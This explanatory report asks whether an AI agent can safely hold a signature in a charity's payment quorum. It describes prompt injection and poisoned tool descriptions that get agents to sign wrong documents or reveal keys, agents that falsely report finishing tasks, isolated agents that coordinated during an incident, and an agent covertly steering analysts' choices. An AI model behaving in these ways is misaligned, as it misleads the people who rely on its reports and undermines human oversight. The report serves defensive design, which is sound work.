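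AI judges also struggle to tell whether somebody has done what they claim. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that wrongly reported finishing a task, such as a retail agent that claimed to have processed a return. The usual safeguard is an AI judge that reads the agent's record. Simple detectors found four to eight times as many false claims as the best judge, for the same amount of human checking. The rate of false claims was 3% in settings where an independent process could verify the agent's actions, and 44% to 52% elsewhere.

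*Catching One in Five* (2026) compares an AI judge with human review of agents that handle real transactions. The judge caught only about a fifth of the problems. The paper also cites Jain and colleagues (2025), who found that judges identified fewer than 25% of bad answers, a weakness that overall accuracy can hide.

The test closest to checking an invoice is *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025), which used a model to check about 7,000 fields in 200 applications. On average, 76% of the checks needed no human intervention. That figure includes checks the model got wrong in an obvious way, such as misplacing a digit, so it isn't an accuracy rate. A person reading the model's report would spot such a mistake, but quorum members who saw only its approval wouldn't.

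### Which results apply to a signer?

The experiments on AI-written text apply least directly, because they made models choose between two descriptions, while a signer judges one invoice against a standard. A slight preference for polished prose would change the result only when the agent was already undecided. Żatuchin also found that the order of the descriptions decided about 40% of the choices in a typical run where the data recorded that order. An agent judging a single request would not have this problem.

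The replacement experiments are good evidence for recusal because they involve a yes-or-no decision that a signer could face. They provide almost no evidence about ordinary invoices, where the agent normally has no stake. The sycophancy experiments mostly used questions with known answers. They give good reason to expect that a confident note will influence an AI signer, but the charity can't use them to estimate how often such a note will turn a refusal into an approval.

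Auto mode's reviewer does the same job as a signer, but it has the advantage that dangerous commands usually look dangerous, because the text states what the computer will do. A good forged invoice looks genuine, and the evidence against it may be in the bank's records or at the building site. The charity's agent could therefore do considerably worse than auto mode unless it can check those sources.

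The charity can get better evidence by testing the agent on the charity's own paperwork. The agent would have to approve none of about 150 varied forgeries for the charity to be 95% confident that it approves fewer than 2% of forgeries like these. The test should also include genuine invoices, to measure false refusals, and the directors should take it too, to show whether they miss the same forgeries as the agent. The charity would need to repeat the test whenever the developer updates the model. Even then, a real forger might use a trick that the test didn't include.

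## Can an AI's signature be captured, and would several AI signers fail together?

A test on forged invoices measures the agent's judgement when nobody is interfering with it. Someone who captures the agent can make it approve invoices it would have refused in the test. In the earlier calculation, a captured agent that signed everything let the 2-of-3 quorum approve 19% of bad requests.

### Routes to an AI's signature

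An attacker can target the key itself or anything that influences the agent's decision to use it. Most of these attacks have a rough equivalent against human signers.

| Route | How it could work on the charity's agent | Closest human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | An intruder copies the key and signs without the agent | Phishing for a password |
| Prompt injection | An invoice contains text that the agent obeys as an instruction | A forged letter from the boss |
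| Dishonest tool | A program that the agent uses to look up suppliers misleads it | A corrupt bookkeeper |
| Changed instructions or model | Someone edits the agent's standing instructions, or an update alters its judgement | Bribery or coercion |
| Compromised provider | An attacker inside the company that runs the model alters its answers | A corrupt agency that supplies signers to many firms |

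Key theft is already common. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2025 attack in which malicious versions of a software package collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 programmers' computers, partly by getting AI tools on those computers to search for them. For people, the main technical defence against phishing is the passkey, a key that stays in the user's device. The browser decides which site the key may be used for, so a convincing fake site gets nothing useful. But each use requires a human gesture, such as a fingerprint, so an agent can't use a passkey alone.

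Prompt injection resembles ordinary deception, but a model is easier to deceive in one respect. A finance director would be suspicious if a contractor wrote "approve this without checking the bank details" on an invoice. A model receives both its instructions and the invoice as text, and can't reliably tell which parts it should obey. In another of Ganesan's cases, a malicious post in a public software project got an agent to read its user's private projects and publish their contents.

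A less obvious way to capture an agent's signature is to hide instructions in a tool's description, which the agent reads before using the tool. In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, Sambrook and Sovio (2026) tested a published collection of such attacks on three models, with success rates of 37% to 48%. When they adapted the attacks to document-signing tools, the success rate dropped to between 3% and 9%. But attacks they wrote specifically for signing tools succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts against two of the models, and in none of nine against the third.

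Changing an agent's instructions is a bit like bribing a director, since both change what the signer is trying to achieve. But a director knows she has been offered a bribe and can refuse or report it, whereas an agent with new instructions may have no record of the old ones. A gang can't coerce an agent by kidnapping its family, as the Northern Bank gang did to bank officials, but it could threaten whoever administers the agent's computer.

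Updates can also unintentionally change how easy an agent is to capture. Sambrook and Sovio tested one model, gpt-oss-120b, through two hosting services. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on the first and 14.6% on the second, and different kinds of attack worked best on each. The charity's signer could therefore become more vulnerable while the model's name stayed the same.

Attackers can also practise against an AI signer in advance. Anyone who knows which model the charity uses can often get access to the same model and try thousands of forged invoices on it in private, which they can't do with the finance director.

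### Why a secure key can still sign for an attacker

Secure hardware can generate a key internally and sign with it without releasing it. That stops an intruder from copying the key, but the hardware still signs whatever the agent properly asks it to sign. Sambrook and Sovio, who work on hardware security at Huawei, call this a confused-deputy problem. The hardware has full authority to sign but can't distinguish a request that reflects its owner's wishes from one an attacker planted in an email.

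*Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets* suggests running the whole agent inside sealed hardware. This would also protect the agent's code from intruders, but text in the invoice could still mislead the agent.

Sambrook and Sovio's experiment shows how much risk remains despite the hardware. They gave three models signing tasks with instructions hidden in some of the material, intended to make the agent sign the wrong document or reveal the private key. Each model faced 12 combinations of task and attack four times, for a total of 144 attempts across the three models.

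Without the defences, 26 attempts succeeded, or 18.1%. In eight of these, the agent revealed a key stored in an ordinary file, which secure hardware would have prevented. In the other 18, out of 108 attempts, the agent signed the wrong document even though the key was in a keystore that it couldn't read. (The researchers used software that imitates secure hardware, and separately checked that their system worked with a real security chip.)

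The full system has five layers of defence:

1. Only registered agents can ask for a signature.
2. Each conversation gets its own short-lived session, which records the user's exact request before the agent reads anything else.
3. Fixed rules limit what the agent may sign and how often. If the user already knows which document needs signing, the system also stores a digest, a short code that software computes from the document's contents, and refuses to sign anything that doesn't match.
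4. A second AI model judges whether the signing request fits what the user asked for.
5. The keystore signs, without releasing the key.

With all five layers running, none of the 144 attacks succeeded, and the system completed all ten legitimate tasks that the models attempted. Allowing for statistical error, the true attack success rate could be as high as 2.6%, but the lack of successful attacks mostly follows from the design. The researchers had stored the digest of the right document before each attack, so a different document couldn't pass, and there was no longer a key file to steal.

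The 18.1% figure is harder to apply elsewhere. The researchers told the models to follow all the instructions they found, which probably made them easier to attack. They also left out a fourth model, which resisted 47 of 48 attacks without any of the defences. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the defences than about how often a typical agent would be fooled.

### What happens when nobody has named the document

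The digest helps only when somebody knows the right document in advance. Otherwise the system relies on the AI judge or on a person, and the judge was easy to fool. In one test, the user had asked for a signature on "contract.txt", and the attacker substituted another file. The judge blocked all 60 attempts when the substitute was called "appendix_b.txt", but none when it was called "contract_v2_final_approved.txt".

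Sambrook and Sovio showed the judge the file's name and size but withheld its contents, so that instructions hidden in the document couldn't influence the judge. The judge's main clue was therefore the file's name, which the attacker could choose.

Sambrook and Sovio's system therefore asks a human whenever nobody has stored a digest, even if the judge approves. This rule cut the success rate of the specially written tool attacks to zero, from 87% for one model and 100% for another. The judge had approved every request the rule stopped. They conclude that their guarantee depends on this rule.

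But no human took part in these tests. The attackers' requests went unanswered until they timed out, which the system treats as a refusal, and software automatically approved the legitimate requests. The zero shows that the system requested approval every time, but not that a person would have refused. Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of dangerous commands, which is a reason to doubt that a person would have.

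Sambrook and Sovio suggest using the same method for payments by recording the amount and recipient before an agent reads the invoice. When the charity signs its contract with the contractor, the directors could record the $600,000 and the contractor's account number. Software would then reject a forged invoice that listed a different account, however persuasive it was. The check wouldn't show whether the contractor had finished the work. But against the most common kind of forgery, where someone changes the bank details, it would provide much of the protection the charity wants from the agent's signature.

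### A named human for each high-risk action

In Ganesan's design, a named person must approve every credential an agent receives and every high-risk action it takes. The person first signs a mandate that lists the services the agent may use, what it may do there, when its permission ends, and which actions need fresh approval. When the agent attempts one of those actions, the system sends a summary to the person's phone. Their approval covers only that action, so the agent can't reuse it.

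The model never handles the keys. It also can't choose which website its signature is for, because the program that runs the agent takes the address from the live connection. This copies the feature that makes passkeys resistant to phishing. A hijacked agent could still misuse the services it is authorised to use, but an attacker's own site would get no valid signature.

Nobody has built the full system yet, and Ganesan acknowledges that people may tire of approving requests. He also excludes some threats from his analysis, including an attacker with administrator access to the computer. That exclusion matters for the charity if the head of operations administers the agent's machine.

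The charity's 2-of-3 rule already meets Ganesan's requirement for human approval, because at least one director must sign every payment. But a forger who has captured the agent needs to deceive only one director, so meeting the requirement doesn't protect large payments as well as having both directors approve them.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If the charity added a second AI signer that ran the same model as the first, and kept the threshold at two, one hidden instruction in one invoice could get both agents to sign and empty the account. Splitting a single agent's key among several machines protects the key if an intruder breaks into one machine, but a hidden instruction could still mislead every copy of the agent because they all read the same invoice.

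Using two different models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

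*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even stronger pattern. Models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer was often outvoted.

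A signer can only approve or refuse, so two signers who both misjudge a forgery necessarily make the same mistake. The useful measure for a quorum is therefore how often signers are wrong about the same requests. Researchers express this as a correlation, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the signers always err together. A standard formula then converts a panel of n judges with average correlation r into an equivalent number of independent votes:

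n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

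Newer models don't seem to be more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. They were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for products in online shops, found correlations of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families.

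| Panel | Judges | Independent votes they are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 2.2 |
| Several models and prompts (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 2.6 |
| Small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small open ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 3.8 |

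Suppose two AI signers each wrongly approve 10% of bad requests and both must sign. If their errors were independent, 1% of bad requests would pass. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, about 6% would pass (1% + 0.56 × 9%). In the earlier example, very good forgeries raised two signers' joint error rate to 3.3%, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.25.

Some of this correlation may arise because some questions are hard for everyone. But when Kohli adjusted for how much people disagreed about each question, most of the shortfall in the panel's accuracy remained. Hossain and colleagues also found that adjusting for difficulty hardly changed the correlation between leading models on their main test.

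Humans share mistakes too, though probably fewer. Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth roughly twice as many independent votes as his panel of models. This estimate favours people because the answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so mistakes that most people make were marked as correct. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, while earlier research typically found 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The human forecasters and the models answered different questions, so this comparison is rough.

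Pairing a leading model with a small open one gives much more independence. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the two groups. But the small models were right just 66% of the time, and the mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the three leading models alone (91.5% against 93.3%). On a harder safety test, the mixed panel did better. The charity would have to decide whether a signer's independence made up for its extra mistakes, including refusals of genuine invoices.

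None of these studies used invoices, and most measured mistakes rather than attacks. Sambrook and Sovio's results suggest that using different models may help more against attackers. In their main experiment, one model signed the wrong document in 11 of 24 substitution attacks but never revealed the key, while another signed the wrong document in only one of 24 but revealed the key in six of 12. An invoice that captures one agent might therefore fail against another. The samples are small, though, and a forger who knew which two models the charity used could look for wording that worked on both.

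Shared mistakes also matter when each organisation has only one AI signer. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had ranked applicants independently, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Similarly, most forgeries could fail almost everywhere while a few succeed at many charities.

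### A panel chosen for its differences

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a quorum of AI validators designed to account for shared mistakes. When an agent proposes a change to a company's cloud systems, such as deleting old backups, the validators decide whether the change is safe.

The system first scores how much damage the change could do. The score depends on the worst aspect of the change rather than an average, so an irreversible deletion scores high even if the data isn't sensitive. Missing evidence raises the score further. If the basic score is 0.6 and the uncertainty counts as 0.5, the final score is 1 − (0.4 × 0.5), or 0.8. In the tests, the least risky changes went to two validators and the riskiest to seven.

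The system then picks the validators one at a time. It gives priority to those with a good record on that type of change, and to those that add a different model or role, such as security auditor or database administrator. It excludes any validator whose past errors correlate too closely with those of one already chosen, and this limit gets stricter as the risk rises. If it can't form a suitable panel, it rejects the change or refers it to someone else.

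Each approval is weighted by the validator's authority in that area and by a confidence score. The score is based partly on the validator's past accuracy, because a model's self-reported confidence isn't reliable. The weighted total must reach a threshold that rises with the risk of the change. A confident refusal from a validator in a critical role blocks the change regardless of the other votes. Before the change is made, a separate program repeats the selection of validators to check that nobody has substituted ones more likely to approve.

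He and Yu tested the system on invented scenarios, 120 of them unsafe and 250 safe, and ran each one five times.

| Who approves | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, no AI | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| One AI checking its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Several copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| The full system | 0.3% | 3.1% |

Several copies of one model did no better than one AI alone, which fits the evidence on shared mistakes. The full system did better than the copies, but some of that improvement may come from better models rather than from variety, because the copies all ran a compact model while the full system could also use two leading ones. The 18.5% comes from an AI reviewing its own proposal, and an independent reviewer might have done better.

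He and Yu also simulated validators whose errors were more closely correlated. The full system approved 0.8% of unsafe changes at a correlation of 0.5, 2.6% at 0.75 and 8.4% at 1. A panel of leading models like those Hossain and colleagues tested would fall near the lower end of that range if their errors were as correlated on this task as in that study. The scenarios did not include financial transactions, and He and Yu did not measure how well human reviewers would have done.

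Validators also need to stay isolated from one another. He and Yu run each one in a sealed environment without network access and delete that environment after the vote. Such isolation can fail in practice. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents meant to be isolated had coordinated during an incident that July.

The measured correlations also go out of date when a provider updates a model, and a small organisation would struggle to measure them. If two models each approved 2% of forgeries, each would approve about three of the 150 forgeries in the charity's test, which is far too few to show how often both approve the same one.

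## Do the humans in the quorum still decide for themselves?

The charity could respond to the risk of capture by taking away the agent's key and requiring both directors to sign. That rule let through 1% of forged invoices in the earlier example, where errors were independent. But the agent would probably still read each invoice, draft the payment and write the note that the directors see with the request. A forger who captured the agent could no longer get its signature, but could still make it tell both directors that the invoice was genuine.

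The 1% figure assumes that the agent's note doesn't change the directors' judgement.

### The 86% trial

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) warns that "formal human authorization may not guarantee a human decision". The paper is about AI companies that delegate their own research to agents. Its main evidence on this point is a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent covertly favoured.

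Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial the company ran with its own agent, Claude Code. Fifty professional analysts used the agent to study a fictional farmers' cooperative. They had to work out whether the cooperative's advisory programme made farms more productive and whether to expand it.

Each analyst made four choices of method: how to measure productivity, how to compare results, which farms to include and how to weight the data. Each choice had two reasonable options, and a coin toss decided which one the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know about the coin toss. The agent had to argue for its option without misrepresenting the data, and to back down if the evidence went against it.

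Analysts chose the option the agent favoured between 81% of the time, for the choice of farms, and 92%, for the measure of productivity, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Russian-language news report. If the agents had had no influence, that figure would have been about 50%. On average, an analyst was 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative.

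Many analysts gave up a view they already held. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian report, analysts who had stated a preference before hearing the agent's arguments switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed. Some analysts may have had no view of their own, which would have made them easy to sway.

The analysts don't seem to have noticed how much the agent influenced them. When explaining their choices, 77% used the agent's arguments at least once, but only 15% said where the arguments came from. Of the analysts, 52% thought the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's, but the agent had swayed them about as much as it swayed the others. The charity would therefore learn little from asking its directors whether they had made up their own minds.

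The trial had no randomly assigned group without an agent. Eleven other analysts chose to work without one, and six of them made serious errors of method, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. The eleven also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes against 65. But they were less experienced on average, so these differences may not be due to the agent. The 86% figure doesn't depend on this group, because its comparison comes from the coin toss.

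A bigger problem for the charity is that the analysts were choosing between two defensible options, whereas the question of whether an invoice is forged has a right answer. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian report, points out that people who follow a sound argument haven't necessarily given up their own judgement. The researchers also deliberately strengthened the agents' stances, so an ordinary agent may have less influence.

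The final recommendation is a closer comparison, since by then the analysts had numerical results and a threshold to compare them with. When the agent favoured expanding the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts did too, compared with 36% when it favoured something else. The statistical evidence for this effect is weaker, as TecnoAndroid reports one-sided p-values of 0.037 without adjustments and 0.069 in the main analysis. So the agent probably had much less influence once people had something fixed to check against, although it may already have influenced the numbers they were checking.

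### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In research from July 2026 that TecnoAndroid also describes, Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro asked 3,132 people difficult questions in five experiments. Participants could always say they didn't know, but they did this much less often when an AI offered a deliberately wrong answer. Their accuracy then fell to about a third of its level without the AI, while their confidence almost doubled. Paying them for right answers and penalising wrong ones helped only slightly.

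A signer who doesn't know whether a payment is right should usually hold it until someone finds out. Even if the director started with no opinion, a confident note from the agent could therefore do harm by persuading her that she needn't ask.

Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from relying too much on the information they're given. The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer assistance. The six most skilled readers missed more of the difficult cancers with the computer's help. In another study, estate agents who saw manipulated listing prices relied on them as heavily as students did, but were more likely to deny it.

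People can also trust a machine too little. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment with a diagnostic tool that outperformed two-thirds of the radiologists in the study. Giving radiologists the tool's predictions did not improve their performance on average, partly because they often overrode its high-confidence predictions. The charity's directors might likewise ignore a correct warning from their agent.

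These studies measured individuals' decisions, so they don't show how a group that includes an AI would behave. A second director might challenge the agent when the first doesn't. But if both read the same misleading note, they are likely to make the same mistake.

### The quorum with an influential AI

Suppose a captured agent's visible approval raises each director's false approval rate from 10% to 30%, and the directors otherwise judge independently. If both directors and the agent must sign, 30% × 30% = 9% of forgeries get through, compared with 1% for two uninfluenced directors. Under the 2-of-3 rule, the agent supplies one signature, so a forgery fails only if both directors refuse it. Both refuse 70% × 70% = 49% of the time, so 51% of forgeries get through.

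The 30% figure is an assumption. A more pessimistic assumption is that the switching rates in Anthropic's trial would apply to forged invoices. A director who would have refused 90% of forgeries would then switch to approving 60% of those and keep 94% of her mistaken approvals, so she would approve about 63% of all forgeries.

| Rule, with a captured AI | Directors uninfluenced (10%) | Some influence (30%) | Influence as in the trial (63%) |
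|---|---|---|---|
| Both directors sign, AI only advises | 1% | 9% | 40% |
| Both directors and the AI sign | 1% | 9% | 40% |
| Any two of three sign | 19% | 51% | 87% |

The first two rows are identical because a captured agent always signs. Under the 2-of-3 rule, taking away the agent's key and requiring both directors to sign cuts the rate from 51% to 9%. Excluding the AI from the vote therefore still helps a lot, but when a human-only quorum reads a captured agent's advice, the rate is nine times that in the original calculation. For ten forged invoices of $600,000 each, the higher rate adds an average of $480,000 in losses.

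Extra human signatures can compensate, but it may take several. If each director approves 30% of forgeries, the charity needs four directors to sign before fewer than 1% of forgeries get through.

An honest agent's influence can be useful. Suppose its warnings halve each director's error rate to 5% when nobody has captured it, so that two directors approve only 0.25% of forgeries. Its advice then makes the charity safer overall unless forgers capture the agent in more than about 9% of their attempts. Given the radiologists' results, halving the error rate may be optimistic, and a smaller improvement would lower that 9% threshold.

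### Fatigue, rubber-stamping and divided information

The designs that count only human signatures have problems of their own, and Schrock names three of them in the security section of EP-QUORUM.

The first is approver fatigue. Adding signers doesn't help if they all approve without looking, and it can make things worse because each may feel that somebody else is responsible. If the charity adds a third compulsory signer and everyone relaxes until each misses more than about 22% of forgeries instead of 10%, the three together catch fewer forgeries than the original two did.

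Frequent requests make people more likely to approve without checking. In the opinion piece *What proof of human presence must mean*, Gervais, the founder of a technology company, gives an example from computer logins. Some systems used to show people a code on each of two devices and ask them to approve if the codes matched. The US standards agency NIST no longer accepts this method, because people may approve without comparing the codes.

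Rubber-stamping is approving something without really reviewing it. An AI can encourage this by summarising an invoice well, because a director who has read a clear summary may feel that she has read the invoice itself.

In the third failure, the service that collects approvals gives the signers different information. The finance director might see a message that the head of operations has inspected the work, while the head of operations sees one that the finance director has checked the bank details. Both validly sign the same payment order, but each is relying on a check that nobody made. An agent that writes a separate note to each signer could cause the same failure.

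Schrock wants the software that checks the signatures to flag any differences in what the signers saw. The directors could also compare notes after both had voted but before the money left. That avoids the risk that later signers will copy earlier decisions they have been shown.

### What signing times show

Schrock recommends detecting rubber-stamping by recording when the service sent each request, when the signer first opened it and when she approved it. If the head of operations approves $600,000 four seconds after opening the request, she can't have read the contract. The charity could treat her approval as doubtful, or set a minimum review time.

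A long delay is much weaker evidence of a proper review. The signer may have opened the request and gone to lunch, and anyone who knows about the minimum delay can simply wait before approving. Honest effort doesn't guarantee independence either. The analysts in Anthropic's trial worked for a median of 65 minutes and still mostly sided with their agents.

The times also come from the service that collects the approvals, and that service may itself be under suspicion. Schrock suggests that the service's operator sign the record. An auditor can then check that nobody has altered the times since the record was signed, but not that they were accurate to begin with.

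He also recommends monitoring how often each person refuses. In his protocol a refusal is a signed statement, so it leaves a record and not just a missing approval. But refusal rates are hard to interpret when forgeries are rare. If one request in a hundred is forged, there is about a 60% chance that a set of 50 requests contains no forgeries, and a perfect reviewer would then have the same record as someone who approves everything.

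Pistillo and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which flawed proposals are planted and the human signers' rejections are counted. US airport security does something similar by projecting fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray images. If a director caught all 30 forgeries planted over a year, the charity could be 95% confident that she missed fewer than about 10% of similar forgeries. The planted requests should include misleading notes from the agent, since the charity wants to know how well the director does when the agent is wrong. People may be more careful when they suspect a test, so the result would probably overstate how many forgeries she normally catches.

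Apollo Research tested an automated monitor in much this way when it attacked auto mode. But according to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has published a comparable test of the people at AI companies who review what such monitors flag.

### Voting before the verdict

If the directors vote before they see the agent's verdict, the verdict can't influence their votes. In the example, this would bring the directors' false approvals back down from 9% to 1%. The 2-of-3 rule would still let through 19%, because the captured agent would still sign.

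A director's vote has to be final, or at least hard to change, before she reads the agent's view. Writing down her own view first isn't enough if she can freely revise it, because the analysts who switched sides in Anthropic's trial had already stated a preference.

But if the directors' votes are final before they see the agent's verdict, they can't act on its good warnings. A compromise is to let them change an approval to a refusal after seeing the verdict, but not the reverse. A captured agent then can't persuade them to pay a forger, though it could persuade them not to pay a genuine contractor.

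This remedy is hard to apply when the agent also initiates the payment. The directors know the agent drafted it, so they know the agent's verdict before they open the request. To vote without that knowledge, they would need a person to propose the payment, or a request that doesn't say who drafted it and contains no recommendation.

### Facts that the agent didn't write

Gervais would let the agent explain its recommendation but not supply the essential facts. The approval screen should take those facts from the same record the system will use to carry out the action. If anyone changes the recipient after the approval, the system should ask for a new approval.

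European rules for remote electronic payments require that the payer sees the amount and the payee, and that the code authorising the payment is specific to both. If either changes, the code stops working. Gervais recommends testing an approval system by getting a valid approval, altering the request and checking that the system rejects it. The payment rules are a good precedent for preventing a request from being changed after approval, but they aren't evidence that signers who see accurate details make better decisions.

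Accurate details may not help much against a forged invoice, because the screen would correctly show the forger's account number. A director would see nothing wrong unless the number recorded with the contract appeared next to it.

Accurate facts don't remove the agent's influence either. The agents in Anthropic's trial were told not to misrepresent the data, and they still swayed most of the choices by arguing for one side. An agent can also mislead by leaving things out, such as a complaint from the site manager. The charity could have the system always show the same set of documents, so the agent doesn't choose what the directors see.

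### Making signers show that they understood

In a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, the AI researcher John Schulman proposes that advanced AI systems should seek a human's approval before any consequential action, such as a large transaction or firing someone. The human would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just click to approve it. The AI might have to teach the person the background first, and perhaps quiz them to check that they had understood.

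Schulman calls the idea preliminary and "deeply flawed", and reports no test of it. He expects pressure to drop the requirement because it would slow everything down. He considers it a more serious flaw that regulators, once involved, would face pressure to stop AIs from doing things they ought to be able to do. He compares this to New York's subway, which he says still has conductors because their union lobbied for them.

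The main difficulty with using the quiz in a quorum is that if the agent both teaches the director about the invoice and tests her on it, a pass shows only that she has absorbed the agent's account. Most of the analysts in Anthropic's trial could repeat their agents' arguments, and would presumably have passed. A better question for the charity's director would be one whose answer isn't in the agent's note, such as which account number is in the contract or what the site manager said when she rang him. Finding the answer would take several minutes per payment, which seems reasonable for $600,000 but excessive for $60.

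Gervais doubts that any approval process can prove that the approver understood the terms or decided freely or wisely. He thinks it can at best provide evidence that the expected person deliberately confirmed particular terms.

### Are individual approvals the wrong control?

Some people would conclude that humans should set limits in advance and let software enforce them, instead of approving each decision. Gervais takes roughly this position on most of what agents do. He would require fresh approval only for actions that are hard to reverse, that send money or data outside the organisation, or that widen the agent's own permissions. He also wants records to distinguish a payment that somebody approved from one that went ahead under an earlier general permission.

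The strongest argument for this view is the volume of flagged activity. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, of which people review about 50. At that pace, people would need nearly two years to review an incident that produced 5,000 flags. Even when people do review a flag, they may act too late. In an incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours.

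The charity doesn't have this problem with its largest payments, which may come only a few times a month. It could apply limits to small payments and have the directors check the rest properly. Pistillo and colleagues likewise don't propose abandoning human approval of the most consequential decisions, and they want companies to measure whether it works.

The agent can also influence limits set in advance. There are several defensible ways to set a daily spending limit or decide which suppliers to trust, and Anthropic's analysts followed their agents most closely on choices of this kind. If the charity's agent drafts the spending policy, the directors may approve one bad policy instead of a series of bad payments. They would do better to agree on the limits before asking the agent what it thinks.

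## Does the law let an AI's approval count, and who answers for it?

The law seldom specifies who or what may hold a key to an organisation's payment account. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, lets software agents form a contract even if no human has reviewed its terms. The charity can therefore probably count its agent's signature, unless its bank or constitution forbids this. For a few kinds of decision, however, governments allow only humans to give approval.

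### Decisions reserved for humans

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act comes close to an authorisation quorum. It concerns remote biometric identification, for example by a system that compares faces on street cameras with photographs of wanted people. When the system reports a match, the organisation using it may not act until at least two human beings ("natural persons" in the Act) with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed the match. A second AI that agreed with the first would not count towards the two.

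The rule has large exceptions. It doesn't cover systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, such as a passport gate. EU or national law can also waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, and police and border agencies are among the most likely users of this technology. The word "separately" may not add much. The Act's preamble allows the system's operator to be one of the two people, and suggests that having the system log both checks automatically could be enough. Two colleagues could still look at the same blurred photograph and make the same mistake.

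Nobody has to follow the rule yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their official accounts of the meeting, but it is a political statement with no means of verification. The US government had already promised, in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In December 2024, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out such a decision.

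None of these texts specifies how many humans are required. A US president can order a launch alone, so that decision requires only one human, and the two-person rule applies only to the people who carry out the order. The Lima statement also does not rule out advice from an AI. A president who relied on an AI's reading of radar data could be in much the same position as a director who relies on the agent's note.

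### An AI on a company board

Company boards offer the closest existing case of an AI voting among humans. On 26 September 2025 an AI system, SKAI, joined the board of Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund. The fund's *First in the Region* (2025) describes SKAI as a "digital independent member" with voting rights. SKAI uses a Kazakh language model and works from regulations, the board's decisions since 2008 and other records.

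SKAI has a vote on a board that can set the terms of large bond issues and buy or sell stakes of 10% or more in other companies, according to *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (Ospanov, 2025), an analysis from a Central Asian law firm. The board decides by simple majority, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, which covers 2025. SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings held after it joined.

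At first SKAI sat with six humans, and a seventh joined on 20 December. If every member votes, the number of humans makes a surprising difference:

| Board | Votes needed for a majority | Human minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Six humans | 4 | 4 |
| Six humans and SKAI | 4 | 3 |
| Seven humans | 4 | 4 |
| Seven humans and SKAI | 5 | 4 |

Adding one AI to a board with an even number of humans lowers the minimum number of humans needed to pass a decision by one, because a majority still requires the same number of votes. With an odd number of humans, a majority requires one more vote, so the minimum doesn't change. The seventh human missed that year's three remaining meetings, so if the Fund counts only the members who vote, three humans and SKAI could still have passed a decision.

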